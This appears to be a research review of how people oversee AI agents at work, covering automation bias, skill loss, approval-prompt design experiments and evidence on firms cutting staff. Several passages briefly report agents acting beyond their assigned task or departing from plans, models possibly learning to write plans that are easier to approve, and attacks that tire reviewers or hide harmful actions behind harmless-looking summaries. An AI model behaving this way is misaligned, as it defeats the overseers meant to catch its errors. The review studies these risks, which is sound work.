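Experienced people can oversee a firm's AI agents and still miss most of the mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. She wrote that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that designers couldn't automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

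Automation makes people worse at monitoring a process and at taking it over. Research on vigilance had found that even a motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the process has been doing, which takes time to develop. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that their successors would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the most spending on training.

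The two clerks left at the imaginary claims desk would see only the claims the agent refers to them, so they would gradually lose their feel for ordinary ones. They would need that feel to notice if the agent started getting ordinary claims wrong.

### Do agents weaken their overseers?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summing up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They put much of the blame on developers for building agents that produce plans, actions and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and then relying on users to find the mistakes.

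The evidence for this argument varies in strength. Developers' own accounts and high acceptance rates support the claim of approval fatigue, though acceptance rates would also be high if the requests were harmless. Experiments have long documented *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, but many of them tested tools that make one recommendation at a time. For loss of *situation awareness*, in which a person no longer knows what the system is doing or why, Mitchell and colleagues draw largely on evidence from older kinds of automation, along with interviews and complaints from developers who use coding agents. For loss of skill, they cite research on people who used AI in several fields, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

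They report no new data, and the slogan overstates the findings of the studies behind it. Someone who lets AI write an essay isn't overseeing the AI the way an auditor would. The auditor at the claims desk decides claims afresh, so her oversight gives her practice. It would be more accurate to say that people lose skill when they stop doing the work, and that many forms of oversight let them stop.

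Mitchell and colleagues also infer that poor oversight could feed back into training. If a tired person approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success, later models could learn to write plans that are easier to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and don't document a case.

Some of their remedies, such as planting known errors in the agent's output, would help a firm find out whether it has a problem. If the insurer slipped ten wrong decisions into a clerk's queue and she caught three, it would have a direct measure of her oversight. Other remedies include asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's, moving people between tasks, and having them regularly work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers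 could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance.

### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

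Changes other than a loss of skill could explain the drop in detection. The total number of examinations, including those that used AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, which was equally long, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than the rate without AI in the first period. Randomised trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so this low figure suggests that something besides skill had changed.

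Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to direct their attention, a habit that might reverse more quickly than a loss of skill. A stronger study would introduce the AI at different centres in random order and compare unaided detection at centres that have it with detection at centres that don't have it yet. The Polish result is a good reason to run such a study, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

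### How strongly defaults hold

Product design can also affect oversight before anyone gets tired, because many people keep the default setting. The standard evidence comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically in 1998. Employees could opt out, whereas earlier recruits had to sign up. Participation was 86% among those hired after the change and 49% among those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. About three quarters of the new participants also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, a rate few people had chosen for themselves.

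Madrian and Shea compared people hired at different times rather than assigning them at random, but a gap this large between neighbouring groups at the same company is hard to explain without the default. Some employees may have taken the default as advice. A Claude Code user could likewise assume that Anthropic recommends auto mode for her work because new sessions start in it.

The comparison with pensions is weaker for a default that asks permission. An employee can forget about her pension contribution for years, but each approval prompt reminds a user that she could turn the prompts off, while auto-approve doesn't remind her that she could turn them back on. Users should therefore be more likely to keep a default that removes prompts than one that requires them. The usage records fit this, since many experienced Claude Code users had turned the prompts off. If so, switching a default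 away from human approval will change users' behaviour more than switching it back.

### Experiments on the design of checkpoints

Delaying the AI's answer can reduce automation bias. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion or click to see it. People who used these slower designs followed wrong suggestions less often, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The delay mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a firm can't assume that it will help everyone.

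More recent experiments have tested how people approve an agent's work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of granting permission. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, compared the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex with a structured plan that developers could edit and comment on in place. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared one check at the end of a task with several along the way. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) varied whether people could edit an agent's plan, approve or correct its steps, or both.

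| Study | Sample and task | Designs compared | Errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 113 people without software backgrounds; a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of them beyond the assigned task | Approve every action / approve what a model flags / set rules in advance | Blocked 60% / 54% / 40% of the 7 actions | 142 / 120 / 129 seconds |
| Felder and colleagues | 16 developers; plan a feature for a bookmark manager | Ordinary plan mode / structured plan | 7 / 15 requests to correct or add required behaviour | 8.2 / 18.0 minutes of review and revision |
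| *When Should Users Check?* | 48 people; simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game | Check at the end / checks along the way | One planted error to find in six of every seven trials | 265 / 229 seconds per task |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | 248 people; six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight | Fully automatic / edit plan / approve steps / both | Correct results in 54% / 47% / 53% / 56% of tasks | About 10 minutes extra for people who did both, on a planned 30 |

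In Yan's study, participants who set rules in advance could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. They then approved most of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action without stopping any that the task required, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control won't show which design protects them.

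Some of the actions counted were not mistakes. Yan classed anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed and may well have wanted. Participants also weren't risking their own money or messages. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the result doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

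In Felder and colleagues' experiment, developers made 20 requests for tests or other evidence with the structured plan, compared with six in ordinary plan mode. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the structured plan, but they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. The quiz could easily have missed a modest gain in understanding, since 16 people answered just three questions each. Even so, a design that raises confidence more than understanding could lead people to approve plans they shouldn't.

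Agents then carried out all 32 plans, and attempted the same features 16 more times without a plan. Every version passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, so the extra ten minutes of review made no difference that the tests could detect. However, the tests had gaps, since one version from the ordinary plan mode passed despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes. The experiment is good evidence that an interface can get people to engage with a plan, but it provides almost no evidence on whether this prevents mistakes.

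*When Should Users Check?* found that checking an agent's work along the way saved time mainly by catching early mistakes, which spoiled the steps that followed. These checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The time saved also depends on how often the agent fails. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, only 35% of runs finish without an error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 90% of runs do, and most checks along the way would find nothing wrong. The experiment probably overstated the saving even for the agents of 2025, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error.

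*Plan-Then-Execute* found that more user involvement did not reliably improve results. On a currency task with a flawed plan, the agent always failed on its own, and people who could edit the plan got the right result 10% to 13% of the time. On an alarm task with a perfect plan, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own, but only 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not its execution. Participants correctly judged whether to trust a plan only about half the time, both when they could edit it and when they couldn't. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by 2026 standards. Better models write fewer flawed plans, so an untrained reviewer now has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to make a good plan worse.

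### How people oversee AI at work

Unlike participants in experiments, who are given a checkpoint and asked to use it, developers at work decide which checkpoints are worth their time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they oversee agents in four ways. They set limits before the agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it run and review what it has done. They also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so practices may differ at other workplaces.

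*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise found that software practitioners supervise an agent less closely as their confidence in it grows. Only 30.8% of its survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the agent's account of its reasoning because it was too long or took too much attention, and one said that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

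Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners before building their system. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. That can be a sensible use of limited attention, since a mistake in a plan does little harm if someone catches it before the code goes live. It fails if the developer assumes the agent followed the plan and therefore reads less of the code. Felder and colleagues cite research showing that coding agents often depart from their plans.

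An interface can also leave people unsure what their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 psychologists and computer scientists with experience marking students' work. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they later called inefficient. One participant said the layout of the answers had brought back old habits from marking exams.

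The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Two of the four groups left out an accept-or-reject button for each answer because it would encourage people to mark everything again. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers to focus on important ones, such as those with zero or full marks. Some asked for the AI's confidence in each grade and for reminders to take breaks. These ideas are plausible, but nobody tested whether they would help reviewers find more grading errors.

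Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) later studied oversight as part of people's ordinary jobs. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, they spent three months with eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week. They could manage the workload but found the work repetitive, and they didn't know whether their comments changed anything. One objected that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

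After two months, the researchers added five features to the interface and used the tutors' comments to change how the assistant behaved. The tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones. They remained unsure whether their work mattered, because the assistant's behaviour had changed only once. They also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One tutor noticed that they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. No interface could fix this, because the teaching staff had never decided what a good answer looked like.

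The study had only eight tutors and about three weeks on the new interface, so it can't measure how much any feature helped. But the complaints would probably apply to the auditor at the claims desk. If she reopens two claims a week and the agent keeps making the same mistake, she may look less carefully. The insurer can give her a better screen, but it also has to fix the agent when she finds a pattern and tell her it has done so.

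### The case for asking less often

People dislike having friction added to every decision, it takes time they could use for other checks, and some will turn it off. It can also give attackers a weakness to exploit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that could wear reviewers down with requests, or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. If people have limited attention, they might give better answers when a product prompts them less often.

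Suppose a clerk at the claims desk has ten hours a week to check the agent's decisions on 1,000 claims, 30 of which are wrong. If she has to approve every claim, she has 36 seconds for each and might catch 10% of the errors, or three. If she reviews only the 50 claims that the agent refers to her, she has 12 minutes for each and might catch 80% of the 10 errors among them, or eight. But if the software chose 50 claims at random, they would contain only 1.5 errors on average, and she would catch about one. Asking her to review fewer claims helps here only because the agent is fairly good at choosing which ones to refer, and finding the other 20 errors still requires an audit.

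Yan's experiment partly supports this. Asking people to approve only the actions a model flagged reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10 and saved about 22 seconds. These people blocked slightly fewer of the unwanted actions than people asked about every action, although the difference is small enough to be chance. Fewer requests therefore did little to weaken protection, but they didn't make people more careful. The model had also flagged all seven unwanted actions, which automated reviewers don't always do. The session took about 11 minutes, too short to expect much fatigue, so the experiment couldn't show whether fewer requests reduce fatigue, the main benefit their supporters expect.

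The share of requests that are bad may affect oversight as much as the total number of requests. In Yan's experiment, where seven of the 18 actions were unwanted, people who had to decide on every action refused about 60% of the unwanted ones. The testers in Anthropic's auto mode study each faced a single dangerous command and refused it far less often. The tasks and participants also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Bainbridge's warning about watching for rare events. Filtering out safe requests makes bad ones a larger share of what remains, but they become rare again as the agent improves.

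The results on plans are mixed. Felder and colleagues got more corrections by slowing developers down, and *When Should Users Check?* found that well-timed checks can save time overall, but *Plan-Then-Execute* is a warning against giving people decisions they can't judge well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a sensible unit of work before a person reviews it, and keeping human attention for decisions that need it, rather than adding prompts everywhere.

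The disagreement is therefore mostly about who chooses those decisions and how to tell whether the choice was poor. A developer can cut the number of prompts in an afternoon and see acceptance rates and speed improve almost at once, but neither figure measures whether people now catch more of the errors that matter. An insurer could test this by randomly assigning clerks to a short or a long queue and planting the same number of wrong decisions in each. The trial would have to run for months, because fatigue and loss of skill take longer than 11 minutes to appear.

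## Interviews, surveys and job data: whether firms replace people

When staff hand work to an AI, their employer has to decide what to do with the freed time. At the imaginary claims desk, an agent that settles 950 claims a week frees about eight of the ten clerks. The insurer could dismiss eight people, leave posts empty as clerks resign, take on more business with the same ten, or shorten everyone's hours. Usage records don't show which it chooses, so evidence on whether firms replace people has to come from the firms.

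### What 58 of Anthropic's customers reported

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 US firms that use Claude and covers nearly 300 uses of AI. The firms included AI start-ups, century-old companies, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the firms for their variety, so the results don't describe the economy as a whole.

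Where interviewees described a clear benefit, most uses (55%) raised output, while 19% cut costs and 7% directly benefited employees, according to a Chinese account of the study, 虎嗅's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Nearly all the uses that directly benefited employees made their work less tedious. Only 1% of uses gave people more time off.

A use that raises output can still replace people. If a firm grows by half without hiring anyone, it has produced more and also employs fewer people than it would have done. Most of the firms described something like this:

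| What the firm did | Number of firms, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Hired fewer people because of AI | About two-thirds |
| Hired more people because of AI | 10 |
| Cut contracts with outside workers | 9 |
| Dismissed employees who refused to use AI | 5 |
| Dismissed employees because automation had eliminated their jobs | 2 |

Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reduced hiring came from firms that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from firms that left posts empty after people resigned, which can shrink a workforce quickly without any dismissals. If 15% of the insurer's clerks leave each year and it replaces none of them, a team of ten will be down to between four and five after five years.

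The entries for the two firms in the last row also leave out people who lost work to AI but were never on the payroll, so a count of layoffs would miss them. One financial company stopped using more than 100 overseas contractors for data work and software development. An executive at another firm said it had dropped an overseas design agency because AI did the work faster, better and more cheaply.

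The figures on hiring depend on what interviewees believe would have happened without AI. Six start-ups estimated that without it they would need, on average, four times as many staff. Some of them might have been unable to afford those people, in which case AI made the business possible and replaced nobody. An executive might also credit AI for a hiring freeze caused more by weak sales, since investors like to hear about efficiency.

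Anthropic interviewed its own customers, which probably left out many firms that had tried AI and given up. A finding of more output and few layoffs suits the company. Reduced hiring is less welcome to the public, though it may appeal to a chief executive considering buying the product. The study is good evidence that firms can substitute AI for workers without layoffs, but weak evidence of how often they do.

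### When managers order the automation

The case most relevant to human oversight is a firm that introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules. Neely writes that the firm then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. 虎嗅 describes this as a cut management hoped to make by doubling each reviewer's speed, but reviewers resisted doing twice as much work. Some could finish a review in two minutes while others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed people up.

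Planned hiring can fall by 90% without the agent doing 90% of the reviewing. Suppose the firm has 100 reviewers and expects its workload to grow by 110%. At the old speed it would need another 110 people. If everyone works twice as fast, 105 people can do the whole job, so the firm needs to hire only five, a cut of about 95%. Every document still gets a human review, but reviewers spend half as long on each one. Whether this weakens oversight depends on how they saved the time. The agent may have spared them from looking up rules, or they may have stopped reading properly. The published accounts include reviewers' speed but not the number of errors they catch.

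When managers impose automation, they often need the experts whose work it threatens to write prompts, design the process and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating to building their own coffin. If experts hold back, the firm may get a system that nobody competent has examined. The five firms that dismissed people for refusing to use AI may have lost some useful critics as well as some people who simply disliked change, but the accounts don't include the employees' reasons for refusing.

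Some managers used AI to watch their staff instead. *Can My Boss See This?* (Heil, 2026) describes a supervisor who began each day with an AI report on the speed and error rate of every member of a 12-person document team. If someone had slowed down, he could ask, "Okay, what happened this hour?" A worker who stops to investigate an odd document will look slow in such a report. She will get credit for her care only if the system can recognise the mistake she prevented.

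At another firm, an agent scored customer-service conversations and sent the results to a dashboard. The scores came from a two-year-old model, and managers didn't take them seriously. The effect of such monitoring on behaviour therefore depends partly on whether people believe the scores.

### When staff experiment for themselves

Employees who automate their own work have more say over what happens to the time they save. One executive complained that staff hid the ten hours a week they had saved so they could spend them walking their dogs. Mark (a pseudonym), a law-firm assistant in the study, wrote better letters with AI than his colleagues did and refused to share his method. In both cases, workers delegated a good deal to AI, but the firm had no immediate reason to employ fewer people because it didn't know how much time the work now took.

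Keeping AI use secret protects jobs but weakens oversight somewhat, because a manager who doesn't know that AI wrote a letter can't decide whether it needs a closer look. Software that staff build for themselves raises the same problem. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, used Claude to build a tool that monitors filtration rates. Of about 100 such tools that the researchers could classify, 80% automated work that people had done by hand. Someone copying readings into a spreadsheet might have noticed a strange one, but the person now responsible for the program may be unable to read its code.

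Managers and staff did find errors. A chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. But the officer caught this late, and had the seniority and knowledge to question the result. Another company decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question by writing and defending those queries. The analysts may also have been the last people to look at how a number was calculated before an executive acted on it.

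A law firm in the study instead had its junior and senior lawyers work together to review AI drafts of some of the documents that the juniors used to write. This keeps two people on each document and gives the junior some practice in judging it. It also takes some of the senior lawyer's time, so a firm that mainly wanted to cut costs would be less likely to choose it.

### Reorganised jobs and lost second opinions

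Anthropic found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles. Some firms combined the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. This may well give staff broader and more interesting work. But when one person both builds and tests a product with an AI, the firm loses the independent check that a separate tester provides, even if it keeps all its staff.

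Other firms moved people to work that AI had turned into a bottleneck, including code review. At a construction company, project managers used to call each site every morning to compile a progress report for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers use the time to discuss more important problems with clients. They have more time for judgement, but they may hear less of what a site foreman would have mentioned on the phone.

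None of these changes depends simply on the type of product. A copilot-style tool can make one person productive enough to take over a colleague's checking role, and an agent can free people to do more checking.

### MIT's study of larger employers

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than 20 companies, mostly large employers in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. The researchers interviewed the technical leaders who built AI applications and the managers and workers who used them. Google and the Siegel Family Endowment paid for the research, so it too had some industry funding, but the companies weren't all customers of one AI developer.

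Across these companies, workers moved from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer-service staff, for instance, stopped talking to customers and began watching a bot's conversations. A firm can thus automate a job and still employ someone whose main task is oversight. Armstrong and Shah compare this with the work of airline pilots and machine operators, and warn that the quality of such jobs varies widely. Someone who diagnoses unusual problems may find the work more absorbing than someone who reads generated text all day.

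They group the uses of AI by the problem each was meant to solve. In the "bottleneck problem", simple tasks take up time that workers need for more valuable ones. In the "learning curve problem", a beginner needs help with an unfamiliar field. In the "cafeteria problem", a worker has to consult experts from several fields, and companies have tried to solve this by having AI predict what the experts would say, based on their past writing. That can remove a human checkpoint without removing an employee. For example, an expert asked about one clause in a contract might notice that another clause is dangerous, but she can't do that if the question goes to AI and she never sees the contract.

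Companies used AI so differently that Armstrong and Shah conclude employers determine whether it leads to better jobs. They also found that employees had considerable discretion over how they used it. The most mature projects tended to address a problem the company had been trying to solve before generative AI arrived, and often needed support from experts close to the work. This favours the explanation that buyers' existing aims guide both the choice of product and its effects.

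However, the evidence doesn't separate the effects of management from those of product design. If two hospitals use different tools and end up with different jobs, either the managers or the tools could be responsible. Armstrong and Shah say that designers of AI tools have some discretion over the skills jobs will require, and they recommend interfaces that help workers stay aware of what a system is doing. Their account is most useful for describing how work changed inside companies during the early adoption of generative AI. It doesn't include the comparable staffing figures needed to estimate how many people each approach replaced.

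### Young workers in US payroll data

Payroll records can show changes in employment that managers don't mention. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, covering millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared employment by age.

Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew among older workers in the same occupations. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Some of this could reflect firms that were struggling for other reasons, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month. A hiring freeze that affected the whole firm equally would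 then cancel out. They still found a relative decline of 13%, which rose to 16% in their November 2025 update. Pay changed much less than employment.

They also tested whether the type of use mattered. They used Handa and colleagues' records of Claude conversations to sort occupations by how much people used AI to automate the work or to augment it. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations with more automation, but did not fall similarly in those where people mostly used AI for augmentation.

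This is the best statistical evidence here for a link between delegation and substitution, but it is indirect. The Claude records show how people in general used a chat product for an occupation's tasks in early 2025. They don't show whether a particular employer had bought any AI, let alone an agent. Programming involves a lot of automation, but it had also suffered from higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology firms, which makes those two causes a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out others that affect young people in similar jobs elsewhere.

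In a more recent summary of the Stanford research, Neely writes that the young workers fell behind mostly because hiring weakened, and that the researchers leave open how much AI contributed. This agrees with the interviews in *Working with AI* and with Wilmers and colleagues' finding that junior posts became a smaller share of technical hiring at Anthropic. Anthropic has also reported tentative signs that hiring of recent graduates and other early-career workers has slowed across the United States.

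### Studies that find little effect

Other data point to much smaller changes. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Yale Budget Lab, 2025) used US household surveys to track how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. The mix had changed only a little faster than it did when computers and the internet spread, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The paper also applied the same distinction between automation and augmentation, again with Anthropic's data, and found that neither was related to changes in employment or unemployment.

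In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records, which let them observe AI use and pay for the same people. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

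These results conflict less than they seem to. A modest fall in hiring of 23-year-olds can easily disappear in a workforce-wide average, and household surveys include too few young people in any one occupation to measure it well. The Danish study mostly covers people who already had jobs, and the chatbots they were using then saved them little time. If each clerk on a claims team of ten saves 3% of her week, the total is less than a third of one job. An agent that settled 95% of the team's claims would have a much larger effect.

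Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, came closer to observing firms' decisions. They treated a US firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment, but not senior employment, then fell at adopters relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. A firm that advertises such a job has probably committed seriously to AI, but it may have planned to employ fewer juniors anyway. The advertisement also doesn't show whether the firm went on to use agents or copilot-style tools.

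Most of these figures end in 2025, before agents spread widely outside programming, so they are better evidence about chatbots and early assistants than about the products firms were buying in late 2026. The lack of large effects in the earlier data is only weak reassurance about agents.

### What users expect and hope for

Part of the demand for replacement might come from the people who use AI. In spring 2026 Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their sessions. About 10% thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their jobs within a year, slightly below the usual US rate of job loss. Of those, 38% mentioned AI when asked for the reason, which is about 4% of all respondents. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose a job above 60%.

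People who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job, and more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. To test whether enthusiasts might both delegate more and expect better outcomes, Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, and the result barely changed. But length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm, and people who have already lost their jobs may no longer have an account to survey.

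Delegating a task yourself also differs from having your manager delegate it. A clerk who hands her own letters to Claude can use the time for something she values more. The document reviewers didn't choose their agent, and their managers decided what would happen to the time it saved. Anthropic's survey mostly covers people who delegate their own tasks, so the optimism it found can't be extended to workers whose managers delegate for them. In Anthropic's earlier interviews with 81,000 users, those in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their work three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter.

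When asked what they hoped an economy with AI would look like in ten years, over half of the survey's respondents described working with AI in jobs that still felt meaningful. Just over half hoped AI would automate tedious work and leave them more free time. Many people evidently want both, depending on the task, so these answers wouldn't justify building only assistants or only agents. The sample also leans heavily toward technical workers and managers, and only 12% of respondents were women.

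### The traits workers want and the traits developers plan

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers how important various traits would be in an AI that helped with particular tasks. Both groups rated tasks from the same set of 171, and the workers rated ones they knew well. Developers favoured polite, strict and imaginative systems, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Both groups wanted systems that adapted to the user.

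The gap suggests that developers don't simply build what users ask for. But the developers were recruited online and mostly worked in software, data or IT, and few could have influenced whether a major AI company sells an agent or an assistant. Their answers also describe intentions, which may differ from what they build.

Workers' preferences have mixed implications for oversight. A straightforward AI that flags its uncertainty would be easier to supervise than one that tries to please. But workers often saw strictness as needless friction, and approval prompts add friction. Giving workers the tool they prefer could therefore mean that the product makes them stop and look less often.

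Ranjit and colleagues also found that workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with freedom and happiness. The researchers had GPT-4o imitate the two groups' answers so that they could cover 10,131 tasks. The main contrast between straightforward and polite systems also appeared in the human answers alone, but the finding that exposed tasks demand more creativity did not, so that finding deserves less confidence.

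### Does the firm's organisation decide?

A strong alternative to the design explanation is that augmentation depends on workers' authority to make decisions. On this view, an AI augments a claims clerk if she can choose when to use it, reject its answer and change how the work is done. If her manager requires her to approve a claim every 36 seconds, even a copilot-style tool leaves her little to decide. An agent could augment her if she chose which claims to give it and could take them back.

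The cases in *Working with AI* fit this view fairly well. Staff who controlled their own experiments kept some of the benefit, while the document reviewers faced pressure to double their output. The law firm preserved its juniors' judgement by changing who reviewed drafts, apparently without needing a different kind of AI. Defaults and approval prompts alone can't explain those differences.

A firm can only give its workers authority that the product lets them use. If an insurer's AI agent sends refusal letters immediately and has no way to hold them, telling a clerk that she has the final say changes nothing for claimants. A large insurer might get the vendor to add a delay, but a small one probably has to accept the product as it is. Even a clerk who can overrule the agent on every claim doesn't gain authority over hiring, and her employer might still leave vacancies unfilled.

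An insurer with four similar claims desks could test whether the product or the way work is organised does more to eliminate jobs and human checks. It would give two desks an agent and two a copilot-style tool. Clerks would control the work at one desk of each kind, and managers would set speed targets at the other. If jobs and checks disappeared mainly at the desks with targets, that would suggest organisation matters more, but if they disappeared mainly at the desks with agents, that would point to the product. Four desks would be too few for a firm conclusion, but a large company or a vendor could repeat the comparison across hundreds.

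None of the studies described here makes that comparison, links a firm's choice of an agent over a copilot-style tool to its later staffing, or establishes that such a choice led a firm to remove a human reviewer. The document-checking firm comes closest, because its plans for hiring reviewers changed along with its use of an agent. But it is a single case, with no similar firm that bought an assistant to compare it with, and the two accounts disagree about whether the cut had happened or was only a goal.

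AI developers know which product each customer bought and when, and payroll companies know whom those customers employed afterwards. Matching the two sets of records, with suitable privacy protection, would allow a much better test of whether firms replace people. The test would have to account for firms that chose an agent because they already planned to cut staff. It also wouldn't measure any loss of oversight, because payroll records don't show who was checking the work.
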